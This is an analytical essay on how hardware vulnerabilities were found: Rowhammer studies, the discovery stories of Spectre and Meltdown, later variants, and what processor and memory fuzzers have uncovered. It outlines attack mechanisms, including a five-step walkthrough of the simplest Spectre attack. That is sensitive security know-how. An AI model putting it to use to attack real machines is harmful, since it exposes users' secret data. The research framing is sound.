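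In *FLIPPYRAM*, presented in February 2026, Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues tested for Rowhammer outside the laboratory. They put an automatic test on about 3,000 USB drives, handed them out at conferences and elsewhere, and also offered the software online. The test ran up to five tools to recover the address formula and up to seven to cause bit flips. Between the end of December 2024 and June 2025, participants sent in 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers.

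Bits flipped on 93 of the computers, or 11.3 per cent. Flips appeared in 27.2 per cent of the sets of results from DDR3 memory, 8.8 per cent of those from the newer DDR4, and none of the 83 from DDR5. The team counted 31.7 per cent of Samsung's modules as affected, 28.6 per cent of SK Hynix's and 2.4 per cent of Micron's. Earlier studies had not found such a gap between manufacturers.

These figures depend partly on the tools and on how long the tests ran. The software recovered a usable address formula in only 45 per cent of cases, and most of the hammering tools cannot run without one. Only 1.3 per cent of the results from computers with AMD processors showed flips, but the one tool known to work well on them was not ready in time for the study. Flips appeared in 4.7 per cent of three-hour tests and 30.7 per cent of sixty-hour tests, though many of the long tests ran on similar machines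 in the researchers' own computer rooms. On one computer the first flip took more than ten hours to appear.

Laboratory studies have disagreed just as much. Heckel and colleagues list rates of 31, 100 and 18 per cent for three samples of 33 to 42 modules, each tested with different software. The outcome depends on the cells, the processor, defences hidden in the memory and how the attacker orders the accesses, so even a perfect simulation of one cell would not show whether a given computer is vulnerable.

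### Would a manufacturer have known?

Memory makers know the dimensions, materials and layout of their chips, while outsiders usually cannot even find out which generation of the manufacturing process a chip comes from. Someone with the makers' information and a better simulator might have predicted Rowhammer. If so, part of what looks like a limit on reasoning is due to secrecy.

RowPress is good evidence for this view. The industry already knew that a row left open can disturb its neighbours, as *RowPress* acknowledges, but outsiders had to measure the effect themselves. Two earlier Micron patents call it "RAS Clobber", and Samsung engineers described it as the "Passing Gate Effect" in a paper that appeared while *RowPress* was under review.

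But the manufacturers' understanding was incomplete too. Samsung's engineers said that hammering injects electrons into the victim cell, whereas a row left open draws electrons out of it. According to the July 2026 study, the two effects can indeed oppose each other, but the RowPress flips seen on real chips come from electrons moving into the victim. If that is right, Samsung's engineers had the direction of the RowPress effect backwards, even with access to the company's own data.

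Much of the secret data also consists of measurements. A company learns how many traps its process leaves behind by testing wafers, and it cannot deduce from the design which cells will be weakest. Olgun and colleagues believe that an understanding of how shrinking affects DRAM is "very difficult, if not impossible" to develop without testing real chips. They may be biased because they built a platform for such testing, but manufacturers discovered Rowhammer through failing computers, which supports the researchers' view. Someone inside one of these companies would need fewer new experiments than an outsider, mainly because the company has already done many of them.

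## How were Spectre and Meltdown found?

Processors should be easier to reason about than memory chips, because people design their logic and the makers publish manuals that describe part of it. Spectre and Meltdown also work on ordinary computers, so nobody needed a heat chamber or a special circuit board to find them. For years hardly anyone suspected such attacks could exist, and several experts who heard the idea thought it too unlikely to test. Finding Meltdown also depended on an experiment that took a few hours when it worked but could easily fail.

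### How the attacks work

The simplest Spectre attack gets past a safety check. Suppose a program holds a list and reads out any item on request, after checking that the requested position lies within the list. To complete the check, the processor needs the list's length. If the length is not in the cache, fetching it can take several hundred clock cycles, so the processor predicts the outcome and carries on in the meantime. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, describe an attack that proceeds as follows:

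1. The attacker makes several valid requests, which train the branch predictor to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker requests a position beyond the end of the list, where a secret byte s lies. The processor reads s before the check is complete.
3. The program's next instruction uses the value it has just read to pick an entry in a second table. The processor fetches the data at address B + 256·s, where B is the start of that table, and a copy goes into the cache.
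4. The length arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards the results. The copy stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 possible entries. The fast one reveals s.

The victim's code must contain a suitable pair of reads. Horn (2018) had not found an exploitable pair in existing software, so he supplied one through eBPF, a Linux feature that lets ordinary users give small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks these programs before running them, but his still leaked about 2,000 bytes of kernel memory per second.

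Another form of Spectre exploits branches whose destination the program looks up in memory. The processor predicts the destination from earlier branches. On the Intel chip that Horn studied, one of the predictors used only the lower 31 bits of a branch's address, so some branches in the attacker's program shared predictions with branches in the victim's. An attacker can train the predictor with their own branch, and the victim then briefly runs code at an address the attacker has chosen.

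Meltdown does not depend on the victim's code. In 2017, operating systems included the kernel's memory in every program's range of addresses and relied on the processor to block access to it. A vulnerable processor detects a forbidden read but does not act on it until the instruction retires, when its results become final. Until then, later instructions can use the forbidden value and leave a trace in the cache, as in Spectre. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues read kernel memory this way at more than 500 kilobytes per second.

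Both attacks leave the program's results correct, and Intel told Horn that a susceptible processor was not necessarily working outside its intended specification. Tests that compare a chip's results with its specification therefore could not have caught the problem.

### How long the ingredients had been available

Robert Tomasulo published an algorithm for running instructions out of order in 1967. Intel brought out-of-order and speculative execution to PCs with the Pentium Pro, whose *Pentium Pro Family Developers Manual Volume 3* is dated January 1996. Kocher showed in 1996 that timing can reveal secret keys, but practical attacks on caches came only around 2005. Horn reported his findings to the chip makers on 1 June 2017, so the discovery lag was about 21 years from the Pentium Pro, or about 12 from the cache attacks.

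Twelve years is the fairer figure for how long the simplest Spectre attack was possible before it was found, because an attacker must be able to read the trace left in the cache. Flush+Reload, which Yarom and Falkner published in 2014, probably made the discovery more convenient but was not necessary. All the discoverers used it, which is an argument for counting only three years, but Horn expected that Prime+Probe, a cache attack from the mid-2000s, could replace it in his attack on branch destinations.

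The other two attacks had shorter lags. Redirecting a victim's branches builds on 2016 research showing that programs can affect each other's branch predictions, so the lag was less than a year. However, the 2016 measurements needed only a PC, and somebody could have made them earlier. Lipp and colleagues describe Meltdown as affecting Intel designs since 2010, which gives a lag of about seven years.

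In 1995, before the Pentium Pro went on sale, Sibert, Porras and Lindell searched Intel's processors for security pitfalls. They described design features that could have unwelcome effects in secure systems, and errors reported in particular versions. They complained that hardware protection received much less scrutiny than software. *Re* (1996), a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list about trusting processor chips, recalls that their paper included one or two byte sequences that stopped the processor. According to the message, they noted that Intel had released no bug reports for the Pentium, and they planned to build a tester to find at least the most obvious errors.

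The 1995 paper was right about the lack of scrutiny, but its method would not have led to Spectre. A tester that looks for errors would pass a vulnerable processor, since the processor computes the right results. As Horn, Kocher and colleagues said in their January 2018 talk *Spectre and Meltdown*, "Not all security issues are correctness issues". The paper could have taught its readers to distrust processors, but the attack also required a practical way to read secrets from the cache, which did not exist in 1995, and out-of-order processors, which Intel had not yet brought to market.

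### Horn and Intel's manuals

*How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History* (Davies, 2018) reports that Horn opened Intel's manuals in late April 2017 to find out whether a processor could handle some demanding code he had written. Two passages that Horn later quoted contain much of the simplest Spectre attack. According to one, the processor can load data speculatively, before it has resolved earlier branches. According to the other, branch prediction, among other things, can bring data into the cache that the program never accessed in its normal sequence. Horn already knew from the Graz team and others that timing can reveal where data is stored. He realized that code he was working with might leak secrets, and then that the problem might extend well beyond that code.

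He discussed this with a Google colleague, Felix Wilhelm. Wilhelm had extended the 2016 research in which Evtyushkin, Ponomarev and Abu-Ghazaleh used the branch predictor to work out where a program's code lay in memory. Horn told Davies that this led to "a big aha moment". The earlier work had used the predictor to learn about a victim, and Horn saw that he could instead use it to control what the victim did.

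Making that work took a lot of experimenting. Other researchers had already published part of how Intel's predictor works, but Horn's first attempts succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. He then ran two copies of a test program on the same processor core, one trying to plant false predictions and the other measuring how often this succeeded. Because Intel's manual mentioned that predictions could depend on "recent program behavior", he put a series of identical branches before the one he was targeting, and the success rate rose above 99 per cent.

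With this setup Horn worked out the predictor's rules one at a time. A difference in an early branch still affected the prediction after 25 further branches, but not after 26. Moving the code around in memory showed that only the lowest 20 bits of each address mattered for this history. He warned that his description of the hardware contained a lot of speculation based on observed behaviour.

The process, from opening the manuals to reporting the flaws, took about five weeks. Someone with only the manuals and the cache literature could have proposed the attack on the safety check, with good reason to expect it to work. The same reader could have guessed that one program might redirect another's branches, but could not have known the predictor's rules without measuring them. Horn measured them with software alone, partly on a computer borrowed from a colleague.

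### Fogh's failed experiment

By his own account, Fogh had the idea before Horn did. In August 2016, *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour to See into Kernel Mode* (Fogh and Gruss, 2016) presented a way to locate the kernel in memory, and Fogh came to suspect there was more to find. He made the connection to speculative execution around the end of the year while preparing another talk. In March 2017, he got a Spectre-style attack working against code he had added to a small open-source hypervisor, a program that runs virtual machines. He did this on his laptop while attending someone else's conference talk, about a month before Horn began reading.

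Fogh wrote this account in January 2018, but his July 2017 post supports the main part of it. In that post, he reported that discarded work leaves traces in the cache, and wrote that an attacker could probably use the branch predictor to influence which code runs speculatively. He called these findings a "Pandora's box". Together they describe most of Spectre, five months before it became public.

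The experiment in the post tested for Meltdown, which Fogh believed would work if four things were true. The processor had to continue after the forbidden read, the later instructions had to run before the read retired, those instructions had to be able to load data into the cache, and the forbidden value had to reach them. Fogh could only test the first three together, and they held. To test the fourth, he made sure that the kernel address he was reading contained 4,096. If the value reached the next instruction, that instruction would fetch data 4,096 bytes further along than if it had received a zero. When he checked the cache, he found that the instruction had fetched the data at the location for zero.

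He also checked his method by adding 4,096 with a separate instruction after the forbidden read, and the trace did move to the new location. His method of detecting values was therefore sound, and he reasonably concluded from the evidence he had that Intel's processor probably blocked the forbidden value itself.

The people who succeeded offered several explanations for the zeros. Horn saw them when the target data was not sufficiently cached. He also reported that his own attack stopped working when he used prefetch instructions after a system call (a request to the kernel), though he did not know why. Fogh had used this same combination to bring the data closer to the processor. Lipp and colleagues, by contrast, found that prefetching slightly improved the attack on some systems.

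Lipp and colleagues describe the attack as a race that is often lost, in which case the processor returns a zero. They could not tell whether the zero appears because a failed permission check masks the value or because the processor substitutes a guess while the data is on its way. They made their program try again whenever it read a zero, which reduced the share of false zeros on one laptop processor from 5.25 to 0.67 per cent. If Fogh's laptop had behaved like theirs, a missing retry would not explain his result, because about 950 of every 1,000 reads would have succeeded anyway. But they also found that the bias towards zero varies between machines and programs, and that the reading rate depends heavily on where the data is stored. On one chip, the rate fell from over 500 kilobytes per second to about 12 when the data was in a more distant cache. For data in main memory, it was below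 10 bytes per second on most systems before they optimized the attack.

Fogh may also have missed rare successes because of how he processed the data. In the first part of the experiment, he set aside the ten slowest of 1,000 runs. If he did the same in the second part, where a successful read would have shown up as a slow run, he would have removed up to ten successes. However, he also checked the location where the data should have appeared and found nothing, so this is unlikely to be the main reason he saw no successes.

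The people who succeeded did not need better equipment than Fogh had. He mainly lacked time, because his job was analysing malware and responding to security incidents, and he did nearly all of his processor research after hours. He returned to the project in July partly because an injury to his climbing partner had freed some evenings. Horn, by contrast, worked for a team whose whole purpose was to find vulnerabilities. Fogh also doubted that the attack would work, which made a negative result easier to accept. Strictly speaking, experimentation limited the discovery of Meltdown, but the missing experiment differed only slightly from the one Fogh had already done.

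### How Cyberus and the Graz team succeeded

Thomas Prescher tried what Fogh had attempted and succeeded in one night. The Taipei Times reports that Prescher, a former Intel engineer who worked at the German company Cyberus Technology, discussed Fogh's post with friends in Dresden in late November 2017. He then went home, started writing code, and had evidence of the flaw by two in the morning. He told Werner Haas, the company's technology chief, who had spent about a decade at Intel.

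Their experience at Intel may have helped, but Fogh's post also gave Prescher a big advantage. It explained the attack, showed that three of the four conditions held, and left one specific question open. Prescher could use Fogh's failed experiment only because Fogh had published it.

The team at Graz University of Technology had known about the idea for much longer. Fogh discussed it with Gruss in August 2016 and with Michael Schwarz that November, and proposed a joint project when he visited Graz in March 2017. Gruss thought Intel would have found such an obvious hole during testing, and Schwarz thought Intel would not have made so big a blunder. Everybody was busy with other work, and they dropped the idea.

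Meanwhile, the team was working on a defence against a lesser problem. Operating systems place the kernel at a random address to make it harder to attack, but researchers had found several ways to discover that address. On 4 May 2017, Gruss (2017), in *[RFC, PATCH] x86_64*, proposed removing the kernel from a program's range of addresses while the program runs. This defence, which the team called KAISER, also happens to block Meltdown, because the program no longer has addresses it could use to read the kernel's memory.

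During the autumn, the Graz researchers noticed that engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft were putting great effort into KAISER without always explaining why. Amazon found that one patch made certain operations take about 400 per cent longer, but still wanted all Linux users to have it. Accepting that slowdown made no sense for the minor problem KAISER was supposed to solve, so the researchers concluded that somebody had found a much more serious attack. On Sunday 3 December they tested for Meltdown, and the attack worked that afternoon. They informed Intel the next day, at about the same time as Cyberus did.

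The Graz researchers had the idea, the skills and the computers for sixteen months before they ran the test. They waited because they had other things to do and thought the attack was very unlikely to work, not because they lacked the insight or the tools. They changed their minds because of how the large companies behaved. Somebody who could test unlikely ideas with almost no effort would not have needed that encouragement.

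But only a test could show whether they were right about Intel. Lipp and colleagues tried Meltdown on AMD processors and several ARM designs. All of them kept executing instructions past a forbidden read, but Meltdown succeeded only on Intel's chips and a Samsung design. The researchers write that the relevant differences are virtually impossible to know without the manufacturers' secret information. An outsider could have deduced from the public documents that Meltdown was possible, but not which processors were vulnerable. Intel's engineers could presumably have looked it up, if somebody had thought to ask. Haas told the Taipei Times that the company operates on a need-to-know basis, which may have kept the people who understood this part of the design away from those who worried about attacks.

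### How independent were the discoveries?

Two of the four reports to Intel drew on Fogh, so the four are weaker evidence that the idea was ripe for discovery than four independent reports would be. Cyberus started from his July post, and the Graz team had heard the idea from him and then noticed the reaction to Horn's report. Only Horn and Kocher's group appear to have had the idea independently. Fogh stresses that Horn reported the flaws before the post was published and had no access to it.

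Kocher began studying the trade-off between security and speed after leaving a full-time job at the chip company Rambus in 2017. His collaborators included Yuval Yarom, who had helped invent Flush+Reload, and Moritz Lipp from Graz. Their Spectre paper combines ideas from side-channel attacks, attacks that deliberately cause hardware faults, and return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together fragments of the victim's own code. Kocher and colleagues write that people had assumed incorrect speculation was harmless because the processor undoes it. The team learnt only after reporting its results that Google's researchers had found some of the same things.

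The discoverers belonged to a small research community. On 5 May 2017, while working on the flaws, Horn replied to the KAISER proposal in a message that went to the Graz team and to Fogh (Horn, 2017, *Re*). Horn and Fogh also drew on the same recent papers about branch prediction. Fogh compares processor research to mapping unknown territory, where everybody starts from the same known edge and so tends to go the same way.

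His own history supports this. Before Spectre, he and Gruss had independently worked on the same idea three times in about two years: a new way of timing the cache, a side channel in memory chips, and the prefetch technique for locating the kernel. Simultaneous discovery was normal in this field, so another case is weaker evidence of a sudden breakthrough than it seems to outsiders.

Horn built directly on recent papers to redirect branches. Those papers mattered less for the attack on the safety check, which needed only facts that had been public for years, so Kocher's remark that the timing was a coincidence is more plausible for that attack.

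A better explanation may be that the field had only just gained enough researchers for several to look in 2016 and 2017. Fogh and Gruss came into contact through Rowhammer in 2015, when Fogh was preparing a talk on it and Gruss announced that he could cause bit flips from JavaScript, the language of web pages. Rowhammer had shown security researchers that hardware was worth attacking. If that drew people to processors, the earlier delay was largely due to neglect, and the shared papers determined what the newcomers tried first.

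### Two variants from 2026

Researchers were still finding new forms of Spectre in 2026. Processor makers had countered the attack on branch destinations by clearing or isolating the branch predictor around switches between a program and the kernel. Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan at MIT realized that some time always passes between this cleaning and the processor's next use of a prediction. According to MIT News, anything that runs in between can contaminate the predictor again.

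Trujillo and Yan's method, interrupt injection, uses the short interruptions in which a processor deals with timers, network traffic and other hardware. Linux lets ordinary programs set timers to the nanosecond. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the gap is only two instructions long on AMD's Zen 2 processors. Trujillo and Yan still timed interrupts to fall within it. Their complete attack read kernel memory with 91.97 per cent accuracy and recovered the protected record of the administrator's password, according to Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back*.

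The idea was already old in software security. Programs often check something and use it a moment later, and an attacker can change it in between. Programmers call this a "time of check to time of use" flaw, and Trujillo and Yan named their class of attacks TONTOU, for "time of neutralization to time of use". Anyone who knew that flaw and the order of steps in the processor defences could have made the connection. It took experiments to show that an attacker could reliably exploit such a short gap.

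Trujillo and Yan consider TONTOU a class of attacks. Intel in effect disagrees, since its *TONTOU* (2026) relates the behaviour to scenarios the company had already documented. Intel had not seen a complete real-world attack on its processors and left its guidance unchanged, while AMD said it would release a patch. Under the broad grouping used here, interrupt injection is a new variant of Spectre, because the attacker still plants a false prediction and reads the result from a side channel.

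The other variant, Branch Target Reuse, became public on 29 September 2026. Kovacs (2026) reports in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that the Dutch research group VUSec found it and that it targets just-in-time compilers, which translate programs into machine code as they run. Web browsers, language runtimes and the operating system's kernel contain these compilers. Researchers had known since 2018 that the compilers were a promising place to look. Horn had attacked the one in the Linux kernel and suggested that others try the more advanced ones in browsers, and Kocher and colleagues had already used JavaScript to read a browser's memory.

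VUSec also had better tools than the first discoverers. *Training Solo*, its paper on an earlier Spectre variant, introduced a suite of tests that systematically examines branch predictors across processor designs, and the group reverse-engineered several generations of Intel chips. In 2017 Horn had to write such tests himself, and he kept no detailed record of them. VUSec has published its tools, so anyone who suspects a new weakness in a branch predictor can now start from working experiments.

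## Do fuzzers find new attack classes or new members of known ones?

So far, nearly everything fuzzers have found in processors and memory chips belongs to a class that people had already described. VUSec's tools help people who already suspect a weakness, whereas a fuzzer needs no specific suspicion, because it generates the experiments itself and can run thousands in an hour. If that were enough to discover new attack classes, computing time would matter more than ideas.

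### What limits a fuzzer

In September 2026, Abarajithan and colleagues reviewed 52 hardware fuzzers. They treat fuzzing as a search with a limited budget. The input format must be able to express the test that triggers a failure, and the guidance (feedback from earlier tests that shapes later ones) must lead to that test before time runs out. The oracle must then recognise the failure, so a fuzzer misses any failure that its oracle doesn't check for.

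Many fuzzers favour tests that activate parts of the circuit that earlier tests left idle, but this guidance helps less than one might expect. Suppose a circuit has four switches, each choosing between two signals. A test can turn all four on and off again within three clock cycles, which counts as complete coverage. But over ten cycles the switches can go through 2⁴⁰ sequences, about a trillion, and only one of them may trigger a bug. The review also cites an experiment in which two processor fuzzers found the same planted bugs whether their feedback was on or off, while changing the starting programs changed which bugs they found.

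Twenty-one of the 52 fuzzers compare a design with a reference model of how it should behave. If the model covers only the results of instructions, the comparison misses leaks such as Spectre. Six others only measure how much of the design they have exercised and cannot detect a failure. All but two of the 52 need some access to the design's internals, so they mainly suit manufacturers and people who study open designs. To find leaks in commercial processors, outsiders have had to build fuzzers that work without such access.

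### How Revizor recognises a leak

*Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a fuzzer that tests processors for information leaks rather than wrong results. It checks the processor against a contract, a model of what an attacker may learn about a running program. The fuzzer generates random programs, runs each with many random inputs, and looks for two inputs that an attacker should not be able to tell apart under the contract. If these inputs leave different traces in the cache, the processor leaks something that the contract does not allow.

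Suppose a program uses two tables, A and B, and the cache stores each entry separately. The program reads entry x of table A. Then, if y is less than 10, it reads entry y of table B. The contract lets the attacker learn only which entries the program really reads. Revizor runs the program twice with x = 3, first with y = 20 and then with y = 30. Both values of y fail the check, so the program should read only entry 3 of table A each time. But a processor that wrongly predicts that the check will succeed also reads entry y of table B.

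| | x = 3, y = 20 | x = 3, y = 30 | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict contract: only real reads are visible | A3 | A3 | Yes |
| Trace in the processor's cache | A3, B20 | A3, B30 | No |
| Looser contract: wrongly predicted reads are visible too | A3, B20 | A3, B30 | No |

This violates the strict contract because the cache reveals y. It is also the simplest form of Spectre. The looser contract allows the attacker to tell the two inputs apart, so Revizor ignores the pair. Researchers can therefore filter out known leaks and search for others.

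Formally, a processor complies with a contract if, for every program p, every pair of inputs d and d′, and every starting state c of its caches and predictors,

Contract(p, d) = Contract(p, d′) ⇒ Trace(p, d, c) = Trace(p, d′, c).

Revizor compares predictions only with other predictions and traces only with other traces, so its users don't need to know how the processor works inside. Controlling c is the difficult part because each run trains the predictors for the next one. When two traces differ, Revizor runs each input in the other's place in the sequence. If both inputs leave the same trace when run in the same place, the earlier training caused the difference, and Revizor discards it.

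Oleksenko and colleagues tested two Intel desktop processors with the fuzzer Revizor. Under a strict contract, Revizor took 4 minutes and 51 seconds on average to find the simplest form of Spectre. It took less than six minutes to find microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), a group of Meltdown-type attacks that read other programs' data from buffers inside the processor. The researchers explain that these leaks occur in many different programs, and a fuzzer needs to find only one such program.

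Revizor found new leaks even with the known kinds of speculation allowed. The time a division takes can determine whether a discarded read reaches the cache, so the cache reveals something about the numbers involved. The researchers call these leaks variants of Spectre, and existing defences stop them. An anonymous reviewer who reran one of the experiments found another variant, which the researchers had not seen in their own runs.

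Revizor also tested an assumption behind two proposed defences, that a write changes the cache only once it is final. It found a counterexample on one of the processors but not on the other. An earlier tool that analyses models of processor designs had predicted that writes that were not yet final could change the cache, but testing was needed to show which of these chips behaved that way.

### What fuzzers have found in processors

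*Medusa* (Moghimi, Lipp and colleagues, 2020) describes Transynther, a fuzzer that alters and recombines parts of known Meltdown-type attacks. It runs each result for two seconds while a victim program fills the processor's buffers with known values, and checks whether any of those values leak. It ran about 46,500 tests on three Intel processors, using 26 hours of processor time, and 5,100 of the tests leaked data. The researchers narrowed these down to 100 distinct cases, partly by hand.

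The main discovery, Medusa, leaks only data from certain operations, such as fast copying of long strings, so the attacker doesn't have to sift through unrelated data. The researchers used it to recover a secret RSA key. They call Medusa a variant of MDS, and it draws on a buffer that earlier attacks had exploited. The researchers also drew a more general conclusion by comparing the fuzzer's successful tests. They concluded that a failed read passes on whatever matching data the processor can fetch soonest, and that the kind of fault matters less than where in the processor it occurs.

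*Osiris* (Weber, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) searches for new side channels instead of new ways to reach secrets. It combines three instructions. The first resets some hidden state in the processor, the second may change that state, and Osiris times the third. It runs each combination with and without the second instruction. If the timing differs, the second instruction has changed something that an attacker can measure, even if nobody knows what. In over 500 hours on five Intel and AMD processors, Osiris rediscovered Flush+Reload and found four new side channels. One of the new channels uses the processor's random number generator and let two virtual machines on Amazon's cloud communicate secretly at 95 bits per second.

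Osiris depended less on known attacks than Transynther did, because nobody had to suspect the random number generator in advance. However, its three-part pattern came from known side channels, and it can find only five of the 12 known timing side channels that Weber and colleagues list. It cannot find Prime+Probe, which needs several instructions in a single step, or the side channel in memory chips, which needs particular addresses. The four discoveries are new members of an old class, in which one program times hardware whose state another program has changed.

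*ARCUS* (Murali, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) compares running times of minutes for Revizor, 26 hours for Transynther and about 21 days for Osiris. The comparison is loose because the fuzzers had different targets and the longer times cover whole campaigns, but it suggests that better ways of generating tests can save a lot of computing time.

Zenbleed, which Google's Tavis Ormandy found in 2023, is the best candidate for a discovery outside the known classes. Ormandy's fuzzer generated a random program, then made a second version with extra instructions that force the processor to run instructions in order. The two versions should give the same results, but on AMD's Zen 2 processors they sometimes didn't. When the processor wrongly predicted that it should clear part of a register and then undid the clearing, the register could hold data that another program had left behind.

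The attacker can read this data directly, without a side channel, which sets Zenbleed apart from Spectre and Meltdown. Ormandy's oracle also did not describe any particular kind of leak. But the attack depends on one mistake in one generation of processors, so under the definitions used here it is a serious single bug, closely related to Spectre. It could have become the first member of a new class if other processors had handled their registers the same way.

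### The Transient Scheduler Attacks

The original Revizor ran all its tests inside the kernel. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) extended it to test the barriers between virtual machines, between programs, and between a program and the kernel. In a typical test, a victim and an attacker each run random code, and the attacker records what it can see in the cache. The fuzzer changes only the victim's data, so the attacker's observations should stay the same, except for differences caused by which addresses the victim accesses. The test allows those differences because operating systems commonly let that information leak.

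Switching between virtual machines produces so much noise that two traces can differ even for identical inputs. The fuzzer therefore repeats each measurement and compares the two sets of traces with a chi-squared test, a standard way to judge whether two samples come from the same distribution. It starts with 15 traces per input. If the two sets seem to differ, it collects more, up to 320, and reports a leak only if the difference persists.

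The fuzzer ran almost 30 million programs on three Intel and three AMD processors over 88 machine-days, taking more than 20 billion measurements. It found all six known leaks that could occur in these tests and four new ones, with only two false alarms. One new leak, on AMD's Zen 4, let an attacker in one virtual machine infer data that another had recently used, because the data affected how long the attacker's own instructions took. Another revealed roughly the last 32 values written to memory, including values written by the kernel. The other two exposed processor settings that AMD does not consider sensitive, although the company had said that its processors had no leaks of this kind.

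When the researchers wrote the paper, they did not know what caused the leak between virtual machines. AMD named the two serious leaks Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA). These attacks are new in that the secret only changes the timing of other instructions, whereas in the original Meltdown attack forbidden data reaches the next instruction. But like Meltdown, they provoke a fault and rely on work the processor does before dealing with it, so under the broad grouping they are variants of Meltdown. The researchers had also chosen test conditions in which at least one known leak could occur, so they were searching close to earlier discoveries.

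AMD's later correction shows how hard it is to tell which chips such a leak affects. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that AMD's Zen 5 processors are vulnerable to both attacks, although AMD had said they weren't. They also have a third flaw, which the developers of the Xen hypervisor call TSA-Fill. AMD announced the original attacks in July 2025, and the correction became public in November 2026. Oleksenko and colleagues had tested Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 4, but not Zen 5.

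AMD gave a wrong assurance even though it knew which attacks to look for and had the complete design, so having the design did not make the answer obvious. AMD now says the flaws affect Zen 5 differently from earlier processors. It is unclear whether AMD based its original statement on tests or on analysis of the design, so this is only moderate evidence that manufacturers can't rely on reasoning alone.

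### TREVEX

*TREVEX* (2026) describes a fuzzer that looks for any unexpected flow of data between programs during transient execution. It needs neither a contract nor a model of what each instruction does. According to *TREVEX and VVI* (2026), the fuzzer runs the attacker and the victim on two threads that share a processor core. The researchers tested 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese company Zhaoxin, more than any other processor study here.

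On AMD processors, TREVEX found an attack called Floating Point Divider State Sampling (FP-DSS), which lets an ordinary program, or even a malicious website, read data belonging to the operating system. FP-DSS is a variant of Divider State Sampling, which other researchers had found with Revizor's method, although the TREVEX researchers call it novel. In the earlier attack, a division by zero exposes data left over in the processor's division unit. FP-DSS extends this to calculations with fractional numbers.

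TREVEX also found a new way to carry out Floating Point Value Injection (FPVI), a 2021 attack that makes a program briefly compute with wrong values. The researchers first reported it as a new issue because it works without denormals, the extremely small input numbers they associated with FPVI. AMD replied that existing descriptions of FPVI had never required such inputs, and it filed the finding under the 2021 entry. The finding may therefore not count even as a new variant. It still shows progress, because in 2021 Revizor's developers gave FPVI as an example of an attack that random testing might be too slow to find.

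### Searching for a way past memory defences

Fuzzers have also found new forms of Rowhammer, but only after people worked out what to vary. Manufacturers protected DDR4 memory with target row refresh (TRR), which detects rows that a program opens too often and refreshes their neighbours. They sold this memory as free of Rowhammer and kept the details of TRR secret. When VUSec tried every known hammering pattern on 42 modules, no bits flipped. A fuzzer limited to those patterns would have found nothing, however long it ran.

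VUSec and researchers at ETH Zurich then studied a few chips with SoftMC, the FPGA platform that can control memory directly. They realised that TRR has to track which rows a program is opening and has room for only a few. Known attacks hammered at most two rows at a time. Hammering more rows overwhelmed the defence, though it had seemed a bad idea because each row then gets fewer activations. Newer chips were also easier to disturb, so fewer activations were enough.

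The researchers built a fuzzer, TRRespass, only after this. It hammers randomly chosen sets of rows. VUSec's 2020 summary reports bit flips on 12 of the 42 modules, but its table lists 13, or 31 per cent. The most effective pattern used three rows on some modules and as many as 19 on others. People had worked out that more rows might help, but an outsider could not have known the right number without trying.

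TRRespass hammered all the chosen rows equally often. In 2021, Patrick Jattke and colleagues introduced Blacksmith, a fuzzer that varies how often it opens each row, at what point in the pattern, and how many times in succession. It flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 modules they tested. The samples differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the rise from 31 per cent with TRRespass to 100 per cent suggests that many modules that had passed the earlier test were also vulnerable.

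Both fuzzers found variants of Rowhammer, and both needed a person to notice an unnecessary restriction on the patterns. The search for bit flips then required only ordinary computers with the right memory. The FPGA work behind TRRespass was harder to do without, although someone who had guessed that TRR could track only a few rows might have tried hammering more rows on a PC straight away.

### Does an idea have to come first?

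These results suggest that a fuzzer can explore a class once somebody has had the idea for it. Transynther recombined known attacks, and the developers of TREVEX say their techniques drew on insights from earlier attacks. *Phantom Trails* (2025) criticises processor fuzzers for relying on templates of known vulnerabilities, which can tie a search too closely to past discoveries. People who build fuzzers also often have experience with such attacks. Michael Schwarz, one of the Graz researchers who had doubted that Meltdown would work, helped develop Transynther, Osiris and TREVEX.

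A fuzzer can also miss an attack because of a sensible technical choice. Revizor's developers turned off interrupts to reduce noise, so their tests could not have found Trujillo and Yan's interrupt injection. Adding interrupts might be easy, but somebody has to see a reason to accept the noise.

The best argument against needing an idea first is that a general oracle can reveal leaks nobody has imagined. Revizor's strict contract states only what an attacker should be able to see. It doesn't describe Spectre or even branch prediction, yet the fuzzer found Spectre in under five minutes. Ormandy's oracle required only that two versions of a program agree. With TSA, the researchers had a working leak before they could explain it.

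The principle behind Revizor's oracle, noninterference, is also much older than Spectre. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it in 1982. It requires that one user's secrets have no effect on what another user can observe. The ingredients of the simplest Spectre attack were in place by around 2005, so somebody could probably have built a simple version of Revizor then and found the attack without first understanding how it would work.

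This is partly hindsight, because Revizor's developers knew that the cache was a good place to look for traces and that programs should contain branches with varying outcomes. To find MDS, they also had to make the processor handle certain memory accesses through a special internal routine, a trigger they knew from earlier attacks. But these hints are modest compared with a complete theory of an attack. The essential question was whether the processor reveals more than the program's real memory accesses, and it seems nobody had tested this systematically.

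In 2016, Fogh built Covert Shotgun, a fuzzer that automatically tested whether instructions running on two threads of the same core slowed each other down. Weber and colleagues credit it with finding several such effects. Fogh was close to the idea of Spectre at the time, but his fuzzer could not have detected Spectre because it measured competition for the processor's resources, not traces of discarded work.

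Fuzzers may also have missed new attack classes because they were too slow. In *Hide and Seek with Spectres*, Oleksenko, Guarnieri and colleagues (2023) said that slow testing had so far prevented the discovery of new classes of leakage, and they made testing up to about 100 times faster. Better fuzzers have since found Divider State Sampling, TSA and FP-DSS, so speed and wider test conditions did help. These attacks are more original than the minor Spectre variants of 2021, but they are still forms of transient execution. Making a fuzzer faster does not enable it to detect a signal it does not measure.

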